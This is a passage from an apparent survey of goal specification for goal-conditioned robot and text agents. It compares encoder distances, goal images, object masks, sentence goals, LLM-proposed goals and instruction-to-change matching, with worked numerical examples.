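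The nuisance variables that matter most to a planner are the ones its own actions can change. A planner only compares candidate actions with one another, and the evening light is the same for all of them. If the light adds roughly the same amount to every score, the best action remains the best. But the robot controls its arm, and can improve its score by copying the arm's pose in the photograph. The same goes for the newspaper if the robot can reach it.

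Researchers sometimes count the arm's pose as part of the task. In simulated tests, Nair and colleagues measured how far both the objects and the arm ended up from their positions in the goal image. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can reproduce an image, but a user who wants a puck moved probably doesn't mind where the arm stops.

### How the distance ranks two outcomes

When a robot can't match the whole goal image, the distance between encodings determines which parts it gives up. Suppose an encoder produces four numbers. The first depends on where the cup is, the other three depend on the arm, and the goal image has the encoding (0, 0, 0, 0). The robot has time either to put the cup on the shelf or to match the arm's pose in the image.

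| End state | Encoding | Sum of absolute differences | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf, arm in another pose | (0, 3, 3, 3) | 9 | 27 |
| Cup still on table, arm as in the photograph | (7, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | 49 |

The robot should leave the cup on the table if plans are scored by the sum of absolute differences, but put it on the shelf if they are scored by the sum of squares. V-JEPA 2-AC uses absolute differences, while the planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) uses the average squared difference, which ranks plans in the same order as the sum of squares. Squaring gives more weight to a single large difference. That suits the user here, but it would work against them if the large difference came from the arm and several small ones came from objects they cared about.

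The encoder matters as much as the formula. If another encoder halved the first number, the second state would score 3.5 by absolute differences and 12.25 by squared differences, and the agent would leave the cup on the table under either formula. If an encoder's numbers did not depend on whether the cup was cracked, a cracked cup and a whole one would match the photograph equally well.

The encoder and the distance formula therefore determine which differences count and by how much, as the query does in GS-HER and the variances do in a Gaussian goal. A user can read and change a query, but the weights in an encoder's distance are implicit. Real encodings also don't usually keep the cup and the arm in separate numbers, so even an expert could not simply set the arm's weight to zero.

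The encoder's training determines these weights, without regard to what the user values. Nair and colleagues trained their autoencoder to reconstruct every pixel, which tends to favour things that cover many pixels. Assran and colleagues trained their encoder on video prediction, so that it would represent the path of a moving object but ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A hairline crack in a cup covers few pixels and helps little in predicting the rest of a video, so either encoder might ignore it. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the information in the encoding limits what their planner can do.

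Nair and colleagues found that the choice of distance can affect how well an agent learns. They trained agents to push a simulated puck, using the same encoder but different rewards. One reward used the ordinary distance between encodings, and another weighted each number in the encoding by how precisely the encoder had estimated it. The weighted version has a mathematical justification, since it rewards states that make the goal's encoding more probable, but the ordinary distance worked much better. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small variances in the encoder made some of the weighted rewards enormous.

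*Slot-JEPA* (2026) tests more directly whether this kind of distance measures physical progress, by checking how closely the distance to the goal image tracks the gripper's physical distance from its goal. The match was weaker for the other encoders tested than for the paper's own, even when the distances were computed from images taken after the robot had moved instead of from the predictor's estimates. So bad predictions can't be the whole explanation, and the distance itself must sometimes be misleading. But the test compares distances only with the gripper's pose, and a distance could track the gripper closely while missing what happens to the cup.

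### Photographs of bare walls

In image-goal navigation, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and has to find the place shown in a photograph. Researchers used to take these photographs at random points in simulated homes, with a copy of the robot's own camera. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) object to both choices in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*. A random photograph may show a bare wall or a hallway, which many places would match. The matching camera is unrealistic because a user who wants the robot to check their desk for a laptop would photograph the desk from their own height, with whatever camera they had.

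They propose that a goal image should clearly show one particular object, and that its camera settings should not depend on the robot. To apply the first criterion, they took candidate pictures from all around each object, at distances of 0.5 to 2 metres, and measured two things:

- Object coverage is the share of the object's visible surface that appears in the picture. It has to be more than 70%.
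- Frame coverage is the share of the picture that the object fills. It has to be more than 2%, and the threshold rises with the size of the object.

For the average chair, only 17 of 178 candidate pictures were good enough. Of the 5,347 objects in the training homes, 31% had no acceptable picture and had to be left out. The objects were large, common things such as beds, sofas and televisions, and a program chose the camera positions, so a user taking a quick photograph of something smaller could easily do worse.

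Krantz and colleagues also changed the goal set. In earlier versions of the task, the robot had to reach the spot where the camera had stood. In theirs, it can stop at any viewpoint within a metre of the object from which it could see the object by looking around. The same photograph can therefore specify either a place or an object, and the image alone doesn't show which one the user means.

The task was hard even with clear goal images. Krantz and colleagues trained an agent for 3.5 billion steps. It learned to handle the training homes but succeeded in only 5.5% of attempts in new homes.

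Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritized Semantic Learning for Zero-shot Instance Navigation*, checked how common ambiguous photographs were in a widely used training set. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each goal image as one of six kinds of furniture and household object, or as "wall" or "room". CLIP labelled most of the images "wall" or "room". This probably overstates how many were ambiguous, because there were only eight labels. A photograph of a distinctive fireplace would have to be labelled "wall" or "room", even if it showed the only fireplace in the house.

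Agents trained on such images can do well without recognising objects. Sun and colleagues reduced both the goal image and the robot's view to outlines, and an agent trained on these was about as successful at image-goal navigation as a standard one. Training rewards matching a view, and outlines are enough for that. A robot that has learned to match outlines may be of little use for finding a particular brown chair among others of the same shape.

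Their remedy has three parts. The first is to choose clearer goal images. From several views at each place, the program picks those for which CLIP's probabilities are most concentrated on one of the six kinds of object, as measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. If CLIP gives "bed" 95% and each of the other five 1%, the entropy is 0.16, and if all six are equally likely, it is 1. The second is a more relaxed reward that no longer depends on the camera's vertical tilt. The agent gets 5 points for reaching the right place and 5 more for facing the right way. The third is an extra module that uses CLIP to compare the contents of the goal image and the current view.

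The table gives success rates on Krantz and colleagues' task.

| Comparison module | Clearer goal images | Relaxed reward | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 12.7 |
| No | Yes | No | 14.8 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 10.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 19.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 16.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 22.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the comparison module. The original agent gained about 2 points from clearer images, but the agent with the module lost 3 and benefited from them only when the reward was also relaxed. With 1,000 test episodes, differences of 2 or 3 points could be partly due to chance. But the pattern makes sense if a reward for matching the exact view keeps the agent focused on geometry, even when the image clearly shows a bed. So clearer images may not help much if the agent still learns that every detail of the view counts.

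### Marking the object instead

Another way to remove surplus detail is to mark the part of the image that matters. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with masks like those of GS-HER, except that the 1s and 0s apply to pixels instead of state variables. At every time step, a detector finds the target in the current camera image and sets every pixel in a box around it to 1 and all the others to 0, so the mask changes as the camera moves. The agent receives the mask and the camera image, but no goal photograph.

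The mask can also supply the reward. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, the target looks larger as the gripper approaches, so the researchers base the reward on the share R′ of the pixels that the mask covers:

R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The formula makes the reward most sensitive to the target's size when the target is small in the image. The reward rises from 0.24 to 0.76 when the mask grows from 5% of the image to 20%, but only from 0.99 to 1.00 when it grows from 50% to 65%. The program doesn't need to calculate the object's position in three dimensions.

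In simulation, two kinds of robot arm had to bring their gripper within 10 cm of one of several objects on a table. All the agents in this comparison learned from the true distance to the target and differed only in how they received the goal. Agents that received the goal as a mask succeeded 99.9% of the time, with both training objects and new ones. Agents that received the target's exact position succeeded about 99% of the time. Agents did poorly when the goal was a close-up photograph of the target or a numerical encoding of its description in words. In a separate comparison, agents that learned from the size of the mask did about as well as those that learned from the true distance.

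Masks helped more when the arm had to pick the object up. Here the agent received the mask reward only when the target was between the gripper's fingers, which encouraged it to line up the gripper with the target. Nine of 11 training runs reached a success rate above 90%, compared with two for agents that received the target's position and a reward for getting close to it. In the failed runs, the arm hovered near the object without grasping it. In addition to the masks, the agent had touch sensors and earned rewards for touching and lifting the object.

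The masks also worked on real robots, though results differed between detectors. Shahriar and colleagues trained one arm in simulation, then used a detector called Grounding DINO to make the masks in the real world. The arm came within 15 cm of the target in 92% to 96% of attempts. They trained another arm from scratch on real objects, using the size of the mask as the reward. It learned to reach the objects reliably with a detector called Detic but failed with Grounding DINO, which often marked the wrong thing, so the agent learned to collect rewards from false detections. A detector that is good enough to guide a trained robot may therefore not be good enough to train one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the arm completed only 1,000 practice episodes with Grounding DINO and 3,328 with Detic.

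Even a correct mask can give a misleading reward, because the size of its bounding box depends on the object's angle as well as its distance. Suppose a spatula measures 30 by 4 pixels in the image. When it lies level, its box covers 120 pixels. If the wrist turns the camera by 45 degrees, the box grows to about 580 pixels, although the gripper is no closer.

A mask leaves out the lighting, the arm's pose and the newspaper, so it avoids most of the overspecification of a photograph. But it also leaves out the state the user wants, such as the cup being upright, next to the plate or on the shelf. It marks which object the robot should act on, and the training reward determines whether the robot reaches for the object or picks it up. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a box around the whole cup also can't mark the handle as the place to grip it. They tried masks that followed the object's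 outline, but these did slightly worse, perhaps because they made it harder to deal with new objects.

Giving the goal as a mask makes the vase no safer than giving it as a photograph. The vase is visible in the camera image, but the mask is the same whether the vase is standing or broken. When Shahriar and colleagues had their robot pick up and place objects, they used the trained agent only to reach the object. A separate hand-designed routine grabbed, lifted and placed it, so the destination was not part of the agent's goal.

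## Sentences as tests that many states can pass

A sentence can specify both an object and what should happen to it, while a mask can only mark the object in an image. "Grow any plant" gives a kind of object and a change, but leaves open which plant, where it stands and how large it gets. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, give two reasons for using sentences as goals. A sentence can leave out things the agent can't control, so a robot with the goal of reaching the garden can succeed whatever the colour of the sky. Words also combine into goals the agent has never practised.

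The agent still needs a way to tell whether a sentence is true. Programmers wrote each test for BEHAVIOR's predicates by hand. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an early agent that learns the test from descriptions of what it has just done.

### Descriptions instead of instructions

IMAGINE practises in Playground, a simulated flat square with three objects in each scene. There are 32 kinds of object: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, food and water. Each object is red, blue or green. The agent can move, pick things up and put them down. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The agent receives every object's type, colour, size and position as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images.

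A small grammar with three verbs (go, grasp and grow) produces 256 achievable goals, such as "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow any plant". The researchers kept 64 of them for testing. A simulated partner, which is a program that stands in for a parent, uses only the other 192. Each episode runs as follows:

1. The agent picks a sentence as its goal. At the very start it has no sentences, so it uses random numbers instead.
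2. The partner sets out a scene in which the goal is possible. For "grow red cat", it provides a red cat and some food or water, and fills the remaining place with a random object.
3. The agent acts.
4. The partner lists every training sentence that is true of the final state, such as "you grasp red door".
5. The agent adds these sentences to its stock of goals. It stores them as true of that state, and stores all the other sentences it knows as false of it.

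The partner gives no commands or rewards. If the agent tries to grow a cat but ends up holding a red door, it still gets an example of what "grasp red door" means.

### How the agent tests a sentence

The learned reward function takes a state and a sentence and returns 1 or 0. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the sentence into 100 numbers.
2. A second network turns those into a list of weights α between 0 and 1, with one weight for each feature of an object and of the agent's body.
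3. For each object i, the program multiplies the features sᵢ by the weights and passes the result to a third network f, which returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. If f(sᵢ ⊙ α) is above 0.5 for at least one object, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The weights resemble the queries in GS-HER, except that they can be fractions and the agent learns them from sentences. For "grow", they emphasise how much an object's size has changed. The state also includes the change in each feature since the episode began, because a plant that is large at the end may have been large all along.

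The policy has a similar structure. One network processes each object in turn, and the program adds up the results and converts the sum into a movement. Because all objects share the network, practice grasping cats also helps with grasping doors. When Colas and colleagues replaced this network with one that takes in the whole scene at once, success on the training goals fell from 95% to 40%.

Step 4 amounts to an "or" across objects, so a sentence can mean "some plant has grown" but not "every plant has grown". The test also scores each object separately, so it can't check whether a cup is near a plate. Colas and colleagues leave relations between objects to future work.

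### New goals from old words

The agent invents goals by swapping words. If two known sentences differ in only one word, it treats the differing words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in their verbs, so the agent can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a sentence that the partner never uses. Once invention is switched on, half of the agent's goals come from these new sentences. The learned reward function evaluates the attempts, so nobody has to describe the results.

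This procedure produces 136 new sentences from the full training set. They include 56 of the 64 test goals, along with impossible requests such as "grow red lamp" and nonsense such as "go bottom top".

On the training goals, the agent succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes. On the test goals, it succeeded 76% of the time with invention and 51% without. The test goals cover five kinds of generalisation:

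| What is new | Example | Test goals | Policy without invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of colour and object | grasp red tree | 4 | Very good |
| The word itself | grasp any flower | 8 | Fails |
| Pairing of verb and category | grasp any animal | 4 | Very good |
| Pairing of verb and object | grasp any fly | 4 | Very good |
| What the verb requires | grow any plant | 44 | About half |

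The last row makes up more than two thirds of the test. Without practice, the agent treats plants like animals and brings them food as often as water, so it can't succeed with them more than about half the time. If it succeeded always at the 12 goals in the "very good" rows, half the time with plants and never with flowers, it would average 53%, close to the measured 51%. To reach 76% with the same assumptions for the other goals, it would have to succeed with plants about 83% of the time. So most of the improvement probably comes from discovering that plants need water.

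The agent discovers this without further descriptions. It tries to grow plants with both supplies, and the reward function returns 1 only after the agent brings water, because only water makes the plant bigger. The reward function had learned from animals that "grow" means an increase in size, which also holds for plants. The policy then gradually shifts towards water.

The quality of the invented goals matters. Removing half of them at random still left a clear benefit, but the gain on the test goals was no longer significant when the researchers added a random string of words for every invented sentence that was not a test goal. The amount of description matters less, since an agent that invented goals but received only one true and one false sentence per episode did about as well as one that received full descriptions and invented nothing.

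### Do sentences and states pose different problems?

Colas and colleagues did not compare IMAGINE with agents that take states as goals, such as RIG, because they think the two solve different problems. One reason they give is that scenes vary, so an agent in a scene with three red cats can't reach a saved state that contains a dog and a lion. They also argue that even a reachable state is too specific a goal, since it specifies every object's position and size. They add that an agent trained on states can't be told "grow any plant", and that an agent trained on sentences hasn't learned to reach exact coordinates.

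Full-state goals and sentence goals can both be represented as sets of states. The set for a full-state goal contains a single state, while the set for "grow any plant" contains every state in which at least one plant is larger than it was at the start of the episode. In both cases the agent has a policy π(a | s, g) and a test that returns 1 or 0, and hindsight relabelling works in the same way. The two cases differ in which goal sets the agent's input can describe and which ones the agent has practised.

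A designer can change both. Adding sentences such as "go to 0.30, −0.45" to the grammar would let a user ask for exact coordinates, and the partner could judge them by measuring a distance. But one agent might not be good at both kinds of goal. In AntMaze, training on many kinds of request at once made some GS-HER agents worse. Conversely, an agent trained on states can grow a plant if another program first picks a suitable target state, but a full target state would also fix the positions of the other two objects, which the sentence leaves free.

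The point about varying scenes is stronger. The goal set for "Grow any plant" contains a state the agent can reach whenever the scene has a plant and some water, whereas the agent usually can't reach a state saved from a different scene. Colas and colleagues are also right that directly comparing success rates would be unfair, because growing any plant to any size is much easier than reproducing one exact scene. Both points concern which states are in the goal set and how many of them the agent can reach, so they don't require separate theories of goals.

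### The cactus and the rose

The reward function returns 1 for every state in which a plant has grown, so the agent learns to reach whichever of these states is easiest to reach. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the square, with water 0.3 units to its right, a cactus 0.6 units to its right and a rose 0.9 units to its left. It moves at most 0.15 units per step. Ignoring the widths of the objects, it can fetch the water and reach the cactus in 4 steps, or the rose in 10.

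Growing either the cactus or the rose makes "grow any plant" true. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cactus is worth 0.81 to the agent and the rose 0.60, so the agent waters the cactus. A user who would accept either but prefers the rose gets the plant they like less. In another scene, the easiest plant might be a more distant one that the agent has learned to reach more reliably.

The user could say "grow any rose" instead, but this goal is impossible in a scene that has only a cactus. They want the rose if there is one, and otherwise any plant. The grammar has no sentence for this, and a test that returns 1 or 0 could not rank the two outcomes anyway. The agent also cannot ask the user which plant they prefer.

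More training would not help. The partner correctly describes both outcomes as growing a plant, so further descriptions would only reinforce the reward function's output of 1 for both.

### When the test is wrong

The learned test can also wrongly accept a state that doesn't satisfy the sentence. For example, the agent might put food next to the rose, and the reward function might return 1 even though the rose doesn't grow.

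| Final state | Is "grow any plant" true? | Reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose has grown | Yes | 1 | High |
| Cactus has grown | Yes | 1 | Lower |
| Food next to the rose, no growth | No | 1, by mistake | None |

More descriptions can correct the mistake in the third row, because the partner would not list the sentence for that state. The second row contains no mistake, because the goal is underspecified and even a perfect test would give the same reward for the cactus as for the rose.

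IMAGINE's test made mistakes. In a separate experiment, Colas and colleagues trained the reward function on 50,000 recorded attempts and measured its F1 score, which is high only if the test accepts most true cases and most of the cases it accepts are true. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on training sentences but 0.64 on sentences held out from training, with large differences between runs. A test would score about 0.64 if it accepted 90% of true cases but was wrong about half of the cases it accepted, or if it was right about 90% of the cases it accepted but missed half of the true ones. The first would be worse for the agent, because the policy learns to seek out whatever earns a reward, as the robot arm did when its detector marked the wrong objects.

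### Goals from a language model

IMAGINE can only rearrange words it has already received, and someone has to program the partner. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, removed both restrictions with an agent called LMA3. A language model, the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023, describes what the agent achieved in each episode, proposes new goals of two to four steps the agent has already mastered, and judges whether an attempt succeeded.

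LMA3 acts in a text-based kitchen, where it reads descriptions and chooses commands such as taking a knife or opening the fridge. In 10,000 episodes it collected about 9,000 different goal descriptions, including "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard" and "waste food", although many described similar actions. The judge receives the whole sequence of events, so a goal can also depend on their order, as in moving an onion after opening and closing the dishwasher.

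The researchers also wrote 69 goals of their own, which they did not show to the agent. After training, they searched its stored action sequences and found ones that achieved 98% of these goals. So the agent had come across most of what the researchers thought worth doing in the kitchen. But the kitchen was the same in every episode and the agent stored a list of actions for each goal, so the result doesn't show that it could cook in another kitchen.

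LMA3 chooses among acceptable outcomes by an explicit rule, keeping only the shortest command sequence it has found for each goal. The kitchen contains a yellow apple and a yellow potato, and putting either in the cupboard achieves the first goal quoted above. If the apple takes fewer commands, the agent will always put the apple away, even if the user would rather keep it in the fridge. Each stored sequence also ends when the goal is achieved. If the agent opened the fridge to get the apple and closed it only after putting the apple in the cupboard, the sequence would leave out closing the fridge.

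The judge makes mistakes too. In 100 attempts that people had checked, it rejected 9% of the real successes and accepted 9% of the real failures. The effect of these errors depends on how often the agent succeeds. If one attempt in ten achieves its goal, the judge will accept about 9 real successes and 8 failures in every 100 attempts, so nearly half of the apparent successes will be false. Because LMA3 keeps the shortest sequence, a short failure that the judge accepts can also replace a longer sequence that worked.

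Using a language model to propose goals also assumes that it chooses goals as people do. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a game in which players choose which of six potions to learn to brew. The 175 human players explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the five language models either kept repeating one potion they had learned to make or did surprisingly badly, and different runs of the same model were much alike. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as students helped little. The players chose from a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't show whether language models also differ from people in the goals they invent.

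*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) also addresses impossible goals, using a text version of Playground in which 80% of the goals are impossible, for example because a scene has no water. The agent predicts its success rate for each goal and practises the goals whose predicted rate has recently changed most. It reached at least 90% success on every category of possible goal, while the other methods did so only if an expert had grouped the goals beforehand. These predictions help the agent decide which sentence to practise, but the success test still returns 1 or 0, so it doesn't help the agent choose between two states that satisfy the same sentence.

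*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that can earn different rewards for different successes. The agent plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. Google's Gemini model sets its practice tasks and scores videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The researchers adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences between pairs of attempts, so the scores reflect some human judgement of quality. In a game new to the agent, its scores rose over successive rounds of training until they passed 50 on every task in a fixed set.

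The SIMA Team's scoring instructions reward the agent for completing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. This would help rank a purposeful attempt above one in which the agent wanders before succeeding. But if the instruction were "grow any plant", a direct walk to the cactus would probably score at least as well as the longer walk to the rose.

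## Turning a sentence into one target state

In the plant example, "grow any plant" left the choice of plant to the policy, which watered the cactus because it was closer than the rose. A two-stage design leaves that choice to a generator, which turns the sentence into one concrete target, such as a scene in which the rose has grown. A goal-conditioned policy then tries to reach that target. The policy still favours speed, but growing the cactus no longer counts as success.

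How much this helps depends on how the generator chooses a state. Four states satisfied "cup on the shelf" in the first example, and the quickest to reach was worth −23 to the user. If the generator picks one of the four at random and the policy always reaches its target, the user gets −6.5 on average. If the generator shows the user a picture of each state and lets them pick, they get 10. The design lets a person or another program check the chosen state before the robot moves, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

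### Sampling several goals for one sentence

*Language-Conditioned Goal Generation* (Colas, Akakzia and colleagues, 2020) presents an early system of this kind for a simulated arm with three coloured blocks. The system represents a scene as nine yes-or-no facts: three for which pairs of blocks are close together and six for which block is above which. The arm can physically produce 35 of the 512 combinations, and it had learned to reach all 35 before it received any sentences.

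The generator then learns and works as follows:

1. The trained arm moves the blocks, and a simulated partner describes one resulting change in a sentence such as "get red above green". There are 102 possible sentences.
2. A variational autoencoder learns to produce final combinations of facts from the starting combination and the sentence.
3. When a user gives an instruction, the program samples one combination from the autoencoder, and the policy tries to reach it.
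4. If the attempt fails, the program samples another combination and the arm tries again.

On average, 16.7 final combinations were compatible with a given start and sentence, but the training data contained only 3.4 of them. The generator produced most of the rest. In five tests, between 90% and 95% of its samples fitted the sentence, and 100 samples covered between 93% and 99% of the compatible combinations. It did about as well when both the sentence and the starting arrangement were new.

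The arm carried out 89% of single instructions on the first attempt and 99% within five. It also handled logical combinations of instructions. The program samples a set of goals for each instruction, then keeps only the goals the sets share for "and", or pools the sets for "or". The arm carried out 74% of these combinations on the first attempt and 94% within five. If failures on single instructions were independent, all five attempts would fail for about one instruction in 60,000, but they failed for about one in 100. The researchers explain that the arm failed only when it had knocked blocks out of reach, which choosing another goal cannot fix.

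Colas and colleagues count the variety of outcomes as an advantage. If the instruction is to bring red close to green, an agent trained directly on sentences would slide one block over to the other every time, whereas theirs might build a pyramid or stack all three. A user who wants the blue block left alone would prefer the agent trained on sentences. With about 17 compatible outcomes, each equally likely, a random draw would produce the one the user had in mind about 6% of the time. A program could easily improve on this without retraining the policy, for instance by choosing the sampled goal that changes the fewest of the nine facts.

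The policy also chooses part of the outcome, because each of the 35 targets is itself an abstract goal. "Red is close to green", for example, doesn't specify where on the table the blocks end up.

### Searching for the pose that best fits the words

The block generator needed a partner to describe what the arm had done. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, replaced the partner with a vision-language model, which encodes pictures and sentences as lists of numbers that a program can compare. Their agent is a simulated humanoid with a cube. A configuration q comprises everything needed to draw the scene, such as the position of the cube and the angles of the joints, but no speeds. Its score for a sentence x is

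S(q, x) = (1/m) Σₖ image(renderₖ(q)) · text(x)

where renderₖ draws the scene from the k-th of m camera angles. The dot multiplies the two encodings element by element and adds up the results. Each encoding has length 1, so a score of 1 would be a perfect match.

The search for a target takes four steps:

1. Before any user makes a request, the program creates 2.5 million varied configurations, draws each from three angles and stores the average encoding.
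2. When a sentence arrives, the program encodes it and finds the 256 stored configurations with the highest scores. This takes about 0.03 seconds.
3. A small neural network that imitates the score adjusts each of the 256 to raise its score, while a physics engine pushes apart any bodies that overlap. This takes 2.8 seconds.
4. The full vision-language model scores the adjusted configurations and picks the best, which takes another 21 seconds.

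The policy then moves the humanoid towards the chosen configuration. It learned to do this by practising on configurations from the stored set, without any sentences, and received a reward whenever the humanoid got closer to the target.

The researchers wrote 256 tasks, from "standing up" to "sitting on top of a box". They compared their design with agents that take the sentence directly and learn from the score as a reward. They trained each of these agents on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. The two-stage agent achieved a higher return under the score on 205 of the 256 tasks. This is a fairly strong result, because the other agents had trained on an approximation of the score and the two-stage agent had not. However, the two-stage agent did worse than the other agents when its stored configurations came from random movements instead of a deliberately varied set.

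Searching with several camera angles rules out some bad configurations. When the program used only the front view, the configurations it found scored 0.626 from the front but 0.584 from the left. With three views, they scored 0.615 from the front and 0.610 from the left. For "holding a blue box", the best match from the front seemed to show the humanoid next to the cube, but the side views showed them far apart. Other poses looked right from the front but would have toppled over. A user who saw only the front view would probably have approved these configurations too, so inspecting a target works only if the image shows the relevant details.

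### The best match and the best outcome

The score measures how well a picture fits the words. Vision-language models learn this mainly from pictures and captions on the web, so the highest-scoring configuration probably looks like a typical picture of what the words describe. For "standing up in Usain Bolt's celebration pose", another of the 256 tasks, the user wants the typical picture. For "cup on the shelf", the typical picture is probably an upright cup near the front, in full view. That would rule out an upside-down cup, which few people want, but a parent might want the cup at the back, out of a toddler's reach, where it is harder to see and could easily score lower.

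Cachet and colleagues did not set out to test this. They checked their chosen configurations with four other vision-language models, and adjusting the configurations raised the average score on those too. But all of these models learned to match pictures with text, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a user would prefer. The researchers also report that the adjusted poses sometimes looked more convincing to a human viewer and rarely less so, but this too concerns how well a pose fits the sentence.

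The differences in score are also small. Steps 3 and 4 together raised the average from 0.627 to 0.634, although the poses could change visibly. One state might therefore be much more useful to the user than another, yet score only a few thousandths higher or lower.

Turning a sentence into one configuration also makes the goal overspecified. "Holding a blue box" allows many postures, but the target fixes every joint, and the policy's reward is almost as high for a near miss as for success. If the hands stop five centimetres short of the box, the configuration is close to the target but the humanoid isn't holding anything. Cachet and colleagues acknowledge that being close to the target doesn't guarantee a high score, and that some targets may be hard to reach. The search ignores how likely the policy is to reach each target, so it can choose one that the policy will probably miss over one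 that fits the sentence slightly less well but is easy to reach. Showing the user several high-scoring candidates, each with an estimated chance of success, would address both this problem and the one with the toddler.

Some instructions have no suitable target. The method can't handle juggling or cycling, for example, because no single final pose amounts to doing them.

### Matching a sentence to a change

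A picture of the final state can also be insufficient when an instruction depends on the starting state. Whether an agent has followed "Move the metal pan to the left" depends on where the pan started, so the same final image may show success in one attempt and failure in another. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (GRIF), Myers, He and colleagues (2023) therefore matched instructions with pairs of images from the start and end of a recording.

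GRIF learned from 54,000 recordings of a real robot arm in toy kitchens and on tabletops. Only 7,000 had written instructions. Training has two stages:

1. One encoder turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a pair of start and goal images. On the labelled recordings, both learn to give similar lists to an instruction and the change it describes. The image encoder is CLIP, modified to take two stacked images instead of one.
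2. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with one of these lists as its goal. For the 47,000 recordings without instructions, the list comes from the images, using a later state of the recording as the goal.

After training, a user can type an instruction, and the policy treats its encoding as if it came from a pair of images.

The first stage uses a contrastive loss, which is low when an instruction is much more similar to its own change than to others:

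loss = −log [ exp(c⁺/τ) / (exp(c⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cⱼ⁻/τ)) ]

Here c⁺ is the instruction's similarity to the correct change, each cⱼ⁻ is its similarity to a wrong one, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The full loss also includes the reverse comparison, from a change to the instructions. Suppose τ = 0.1, the correct change has a similarity of 0.8, and three wrong ones from other kitchens have 0.2 each. The loss is about 0.007, which leaves the encoders almost nothing to learn, but they could have reached this low loss just by recognising the kitchen. If one of the wrong changes comes from the same kitchen and has a similarity of 0.7, the loss rises to 0.32, and the encoders have to learn what distinguishes the two tasks.

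He and Myers (2023) report this problem in *Goal representations for instruction following*, an article about the same system. When the wrong examples came from anywhere in the data, GRIF often matched instructions to scenes and ignored the task. They solved this by taking up to half of the wrong examples from the same scene.

The researchers tested GRIF on 15 instructions in three scenes. It did significantly better than every alternative on eight of them and about as well as the best alternative on the rest. An agent that learned only from the labelled recordings completed none. A version of GRIF that matched instructions with the goal image alone failed almost completely, which strongly supports matching them with the change from the starting image to the goal image. It is less clear how new the instructions were, because Myers and colleagues call all 15 unseen, whereas He and Myers describe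 a mixture of new instructions and ones well represented in the training data.

Matching changes also avoids some of the surplus detail in a photograph. A newspaper that stays on the counter looks the same in both images, so the encoders can leave it out. But GRIF turns the instruction into a list of numbers, not a target picture that a user could approve, and the policy determines how far left the pan goes. A user could check the robot's interpretation by searching old recordings for the change whose encoding is most similar to the instruction's. Myers and colleagues used a search like this to measure how well GRIF matched instructions to changes. With only 3,000 labelled recordings, the correct change was among the closest matches 73% of the time.

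GRIF's rules for judging success show how much such instructions leave unspecified. "Put the bell pepper in the pan" counted as done if any part of the pepper was in the pan, so a pepper hanging over the rim would pass. But an attempt failed if the robot tried to grasp a different object and moved it, a condition that none of the instructions mentioned. GRIF is also poorly suited to instructions about how to act, such as "pour the water slowly", because a start image and an end image don't show speed.

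### Replacing the goal image with a sentence

If a vision-language model encodes a sentence and a matching picture as nearly the same vector, a policy trained on goal images should also work with sentences. Hamm (2026) tested this in a master's thesis from Aachen, *Integrating Symbolic Planning and Continuous Control via Multi-Modal Goal Embeddings*, using a simulated arm that has to move a small block, push a cylinder and operate a drawer. He trained policies on goal images encoded by CLIP, and the two best succeeded in 76% and 70% of attempts. When he gave the same policies encoded sentences without further training, their success rates fell to 25% and 34%.

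One reason for the fall is that CLIP's encodings of images and sentences occupy separate regions, so even a correct sentence's encoding is some distance from that of its picture. Hamm therefore continued training with sentences. The table compares the resulting policies with an earlier method whose goal is an unencoded image. The image policy received one picture of the final scene, and the sentence policies received a sentence for each step. Success rates are percentages from each policy's best point in training.

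| Task | Goal image | Sentences, policy A | Sentences, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Put the block on top of the drawer unit | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Take the block out of the drawer, put it on top, close the drawer | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Push the cylinder, then open the drawer | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 76 | 58 | 58 |

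Policy A had ten attempts at each task, so differences of 10 or 20 points on a single task may be due to chance. Success rates also varied by about 15 points between successive saved versions of the image-trained policies, and picking the best version somewhat inflates all of these figures.

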